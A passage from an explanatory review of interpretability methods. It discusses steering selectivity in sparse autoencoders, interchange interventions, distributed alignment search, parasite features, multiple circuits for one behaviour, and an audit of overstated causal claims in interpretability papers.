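The other three concepts have eight values between them, so a "positive sentiment" feature that changed everything equally would have a selectivity of 1/8, or about 0.13. The ReLU autoencoders did better, with a selectivity of 0.25 to 0.31, but their unintended changes still added up to more than three times the intended one. The scores in brackets show that some concepts were much easier to control separately than others. A stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently worsen the scores.

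The generated text sometimes shows that two concepts have been mixed. The researchers steered Pythia towards positive sentiment after the words "It has been found that". When they used an autoencoder trained on uncorrelated concepts, the model continued with "the most important part of the process". When they used one trained on data where positive sentiment and science always occurred together, the model continued with text about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system.

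### Effects that add up without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They steered two features separately, added the resulting changes in log odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They did this for every combination of three autoencoders, two training correlations, two models and two target concepts. In all 24 cases, the R-squared between the summed and actual changes was at least 0.98.

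This is compatible with low selectivity. Suppose that steering two features has the following effects:

| Steered feature | Change in log odds of "positive" | Change in log odds of "science" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 1.5 |
| Science | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3.5 |

The effects of steering the two features add up perfectly, with an R-squared of 1, but each feature changes both concepts. Additivity means that the effect of one feature doesn't depend on the other, so we can predict the result of steering both, including side effects. It doesn't show that either feature controls only the concept it is named after.

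A feature with low selectivity may still be labelled correctly. The language model may have learned that positive words are more common in some domains than in others, so changing its sentiment variable could also change the domain. Similarly, a correctly labelled brightness feature rises when someone makes a lamp bigger. To distinguish a side effect of the feature from a connection inside the model, we would have to steer sentiment while holding the model's domain variable fixed, and we would need to identify that variable first.

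The researchers may also have steered the wrong features. They cite a 2025 study by Arad and colleagues in which the features that detect a concept in the input were almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. But when the researchers instead chose features by their estimated effect on the final-layer probes, steering had larger effects and was slightly less selective. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may also produce activations that the final-layer probes misclassify, and the sentences were much simpler than ordinary text. The results are therefore good evidence that correlational scores don't guarantee selective steering, but not a reliable estimate of how often steering fails in practice.

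### Testing a causal model by swapping activations

We can test whether the network uses sentiment in a particular way by writing a causal model and comparing interventions on it with interventions on the network. Suppose each prompt contains a review followed by one of two questions, "Will she come back?" or "Will she complain?". In the causal model, the network first computes the sentiment S of the review. It then answers "yes" if S is positive and the question is about coming back, or if S is negative and the question is about complaining.

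Suppose the base input is a positive review with the question "Will she come back?" and the source is a negative review with "Will she complain?" The correct answer to both is "yes". If we replace S in the base with its value from the source, the causal model predicts "no", because a dissatisfied customer will not come back. We then make the same swap in the network, using the activations that supposedly represent S. If these activations instead contained the final answer, the network would still output "yes".

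This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. If the predictions hold for every swap, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for the inputs tested. The test is stronger than ordinary patching because we have to predict the output of every swap, including those that create combinations neither input contained.

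Sentiment may be spread over many neurons, so distributed alignment search trains an invertible map φ that turns the activations into new coordinates (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*). We swap the coordinates assigned to S, apply φ⁻¹ to return to activations, and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts φ until the network's answers match the causal model's predictions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match under interventions doesn't by itself tell us where the network represents each variable. The alignment also has to give each variable its own part of the network.

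### How the alignment can do the work

Training φ makes the test easier to pass. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can be aligned with any network that solves the same task if φ can be any invertible function. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated φ can therefore compute what the algorithm would do and arrange the coordinates to produce that answer.

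This was also tested on language models, which had to complete sentences about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. With flexible nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. In another experiment, the learned alignment failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose some false alignments.

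Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the theorem, but it makes sense only if the network represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, though researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. A failed search for a linear map could therefore mean either that the proposed causal model is wrong or that linear maps are too simple.

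Linear maps can produce false matches too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. To see how, return to the number c, which is 3 for positive reviews and −3 for negative ones and has no effect on the output. Let another number, n, determine whether the next verb is "is" (n = −1) or "are" (n = 1), and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

f = (c + n)/√2

g = (n − c)/√2

If a negative base review and a positive source review are both followed by a singular noun, n = −1 in both. Copying f from the source, keeping g from the base, and converting back changes n to 2, so the model writes "are". Swapping in the opposite direction changes n to −4, so the model writes "is". If every pair consists of one positive and one negative review, the test results will all fit the false theory that positive reviews make verbs plural.

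In this example, pairs of reviews with the same sentiment would expose the error, but a researcher has to think of including them. Copying f from one positive review to another leaves n at −1, so the model writes "is" although the theory predicts "are".

This is an example of what the paper calls a parasite feature, where the alignment joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. In a thought experiment, the researchers add a neuron for gender that the model never uses, and make it appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural. They also found parasite features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful feature must pass the intervention test, but that passing isn't enough to show a feature is faithful.

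### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even without a misleading alignment, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", which gives the same answers through different intermediate steps.

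The researchers looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, with some for each algorithm.

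The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network on several logical tasks reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after about four tasks. These networks are extremely small, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to demonstrate it.

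Chen and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2. The task was again to name the recipient of an object. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising connections that the first one used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each achieved 100% accuracy when the researchers removed all other connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid way to perform the task, not the only one.

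One of their results makes this harder to interpret. Without the first circuit, the network is 46% accurate, close to chance, although it still contains about 93% of the second circuit's connections. Either the few connections the two circuits share are essential to the second, or the remaining connections outside the second circuit prevent it from working. In the latter case, a circuit's success on its own may be weak evidence of what it does in the complete network.

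Other evidence suggests that models do have some stable internal variables. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Gemma 2B in which the circuit for matching verbs to their subjects was highly consistent between English and Spanish. One direction, representing whether the subject was singular or plural, drove the behaviour in both languages. Different circuits may therefore depend on the same variable.

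### Matching claims to evidence

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should say which causal quantity they are measuring and which alternatives their evidence leaves open. The table summarises the paper's three case studies.

| Result | What it supports | Stronger claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching some components changes the output | These components are sufficient to change the output on average | They are the mechanism | Tests of necessity and a search for alternatives |
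| A sparse autoencoder has low error and easily described features | The features are one sparse way to rebuild the activations | They are the model's concepts | Conditions that make the solution unique, such as enough variation in the concepts |
| Steering makes the model refuse more often | The direction controls refusal | The model has a refusal variable | Transfer to new data, few side effects, and effects that combine as a causal model predicts |

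In a pilot audit of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues compared each claim's method and wording on the three causal levels. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) were worded above the level of their method, 41.1% by one level and 12.4% by two. These overstatements were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so limited space probably doesn't explain them.

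The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications with human oversight. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers, and 84% needed no correction. Seven language models then classified all the claims again from fixed instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% across models, and was 42% when Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task this way. Agreement on the level of the wording was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The models may also share biases from their training data.

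The estimate also depends on the scoring rules. The audit treated "may encode" like "encodes", and "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if a paper's authors later denied this. Treating such conventional phrases more generously reduced the estimate to 47%. The paper also classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in the audit but as an associational one in its checklist for researchers. The audited papers weren't a random sample either. The audit therefore shows that ambiguous wording is common, but its percentages are rough, and it did not test whether the underlying findings were wrong.

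### Is it enough that a method works?

Many researchers would say that a useful method doesn't need to identify the right variable. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks connected to a practical goal and judge methods by their results. If steering along a direction makes a chatbot's replies more cheerful without causing problems, users may not care whether that direction is the model's own sentiment variable. Méloux and colleagues also take this view seriously, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

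Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one set of inputs may not transfer to another. They cite studies in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when the question was paraphrased, and others in which steering vectors and probes became unreliable on unfamiliar data. For example, a direction that makes text both more positive and more scientific could work well on summaries of research papers but might add out-of-place scientific language to restaurant reviews.

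One answer is to test the method on restaurant reviews before using it on them. This is often more convincing than an identifiability theorem whose assumptions nobody can check for real text, but it requires knowing the new setting in advance and having data from it. If we know that sentiment and topic always changed together in the training data, we can expect the direction to mix them and check for this before anyone uses it on reviews.

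How precisely concepts must be identified also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier needs the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift, since a linear classifier can undo both. Recovering a block of related concepts may be enough for steering, but editing a particular piece of knowledge requires recovering the individual factor.
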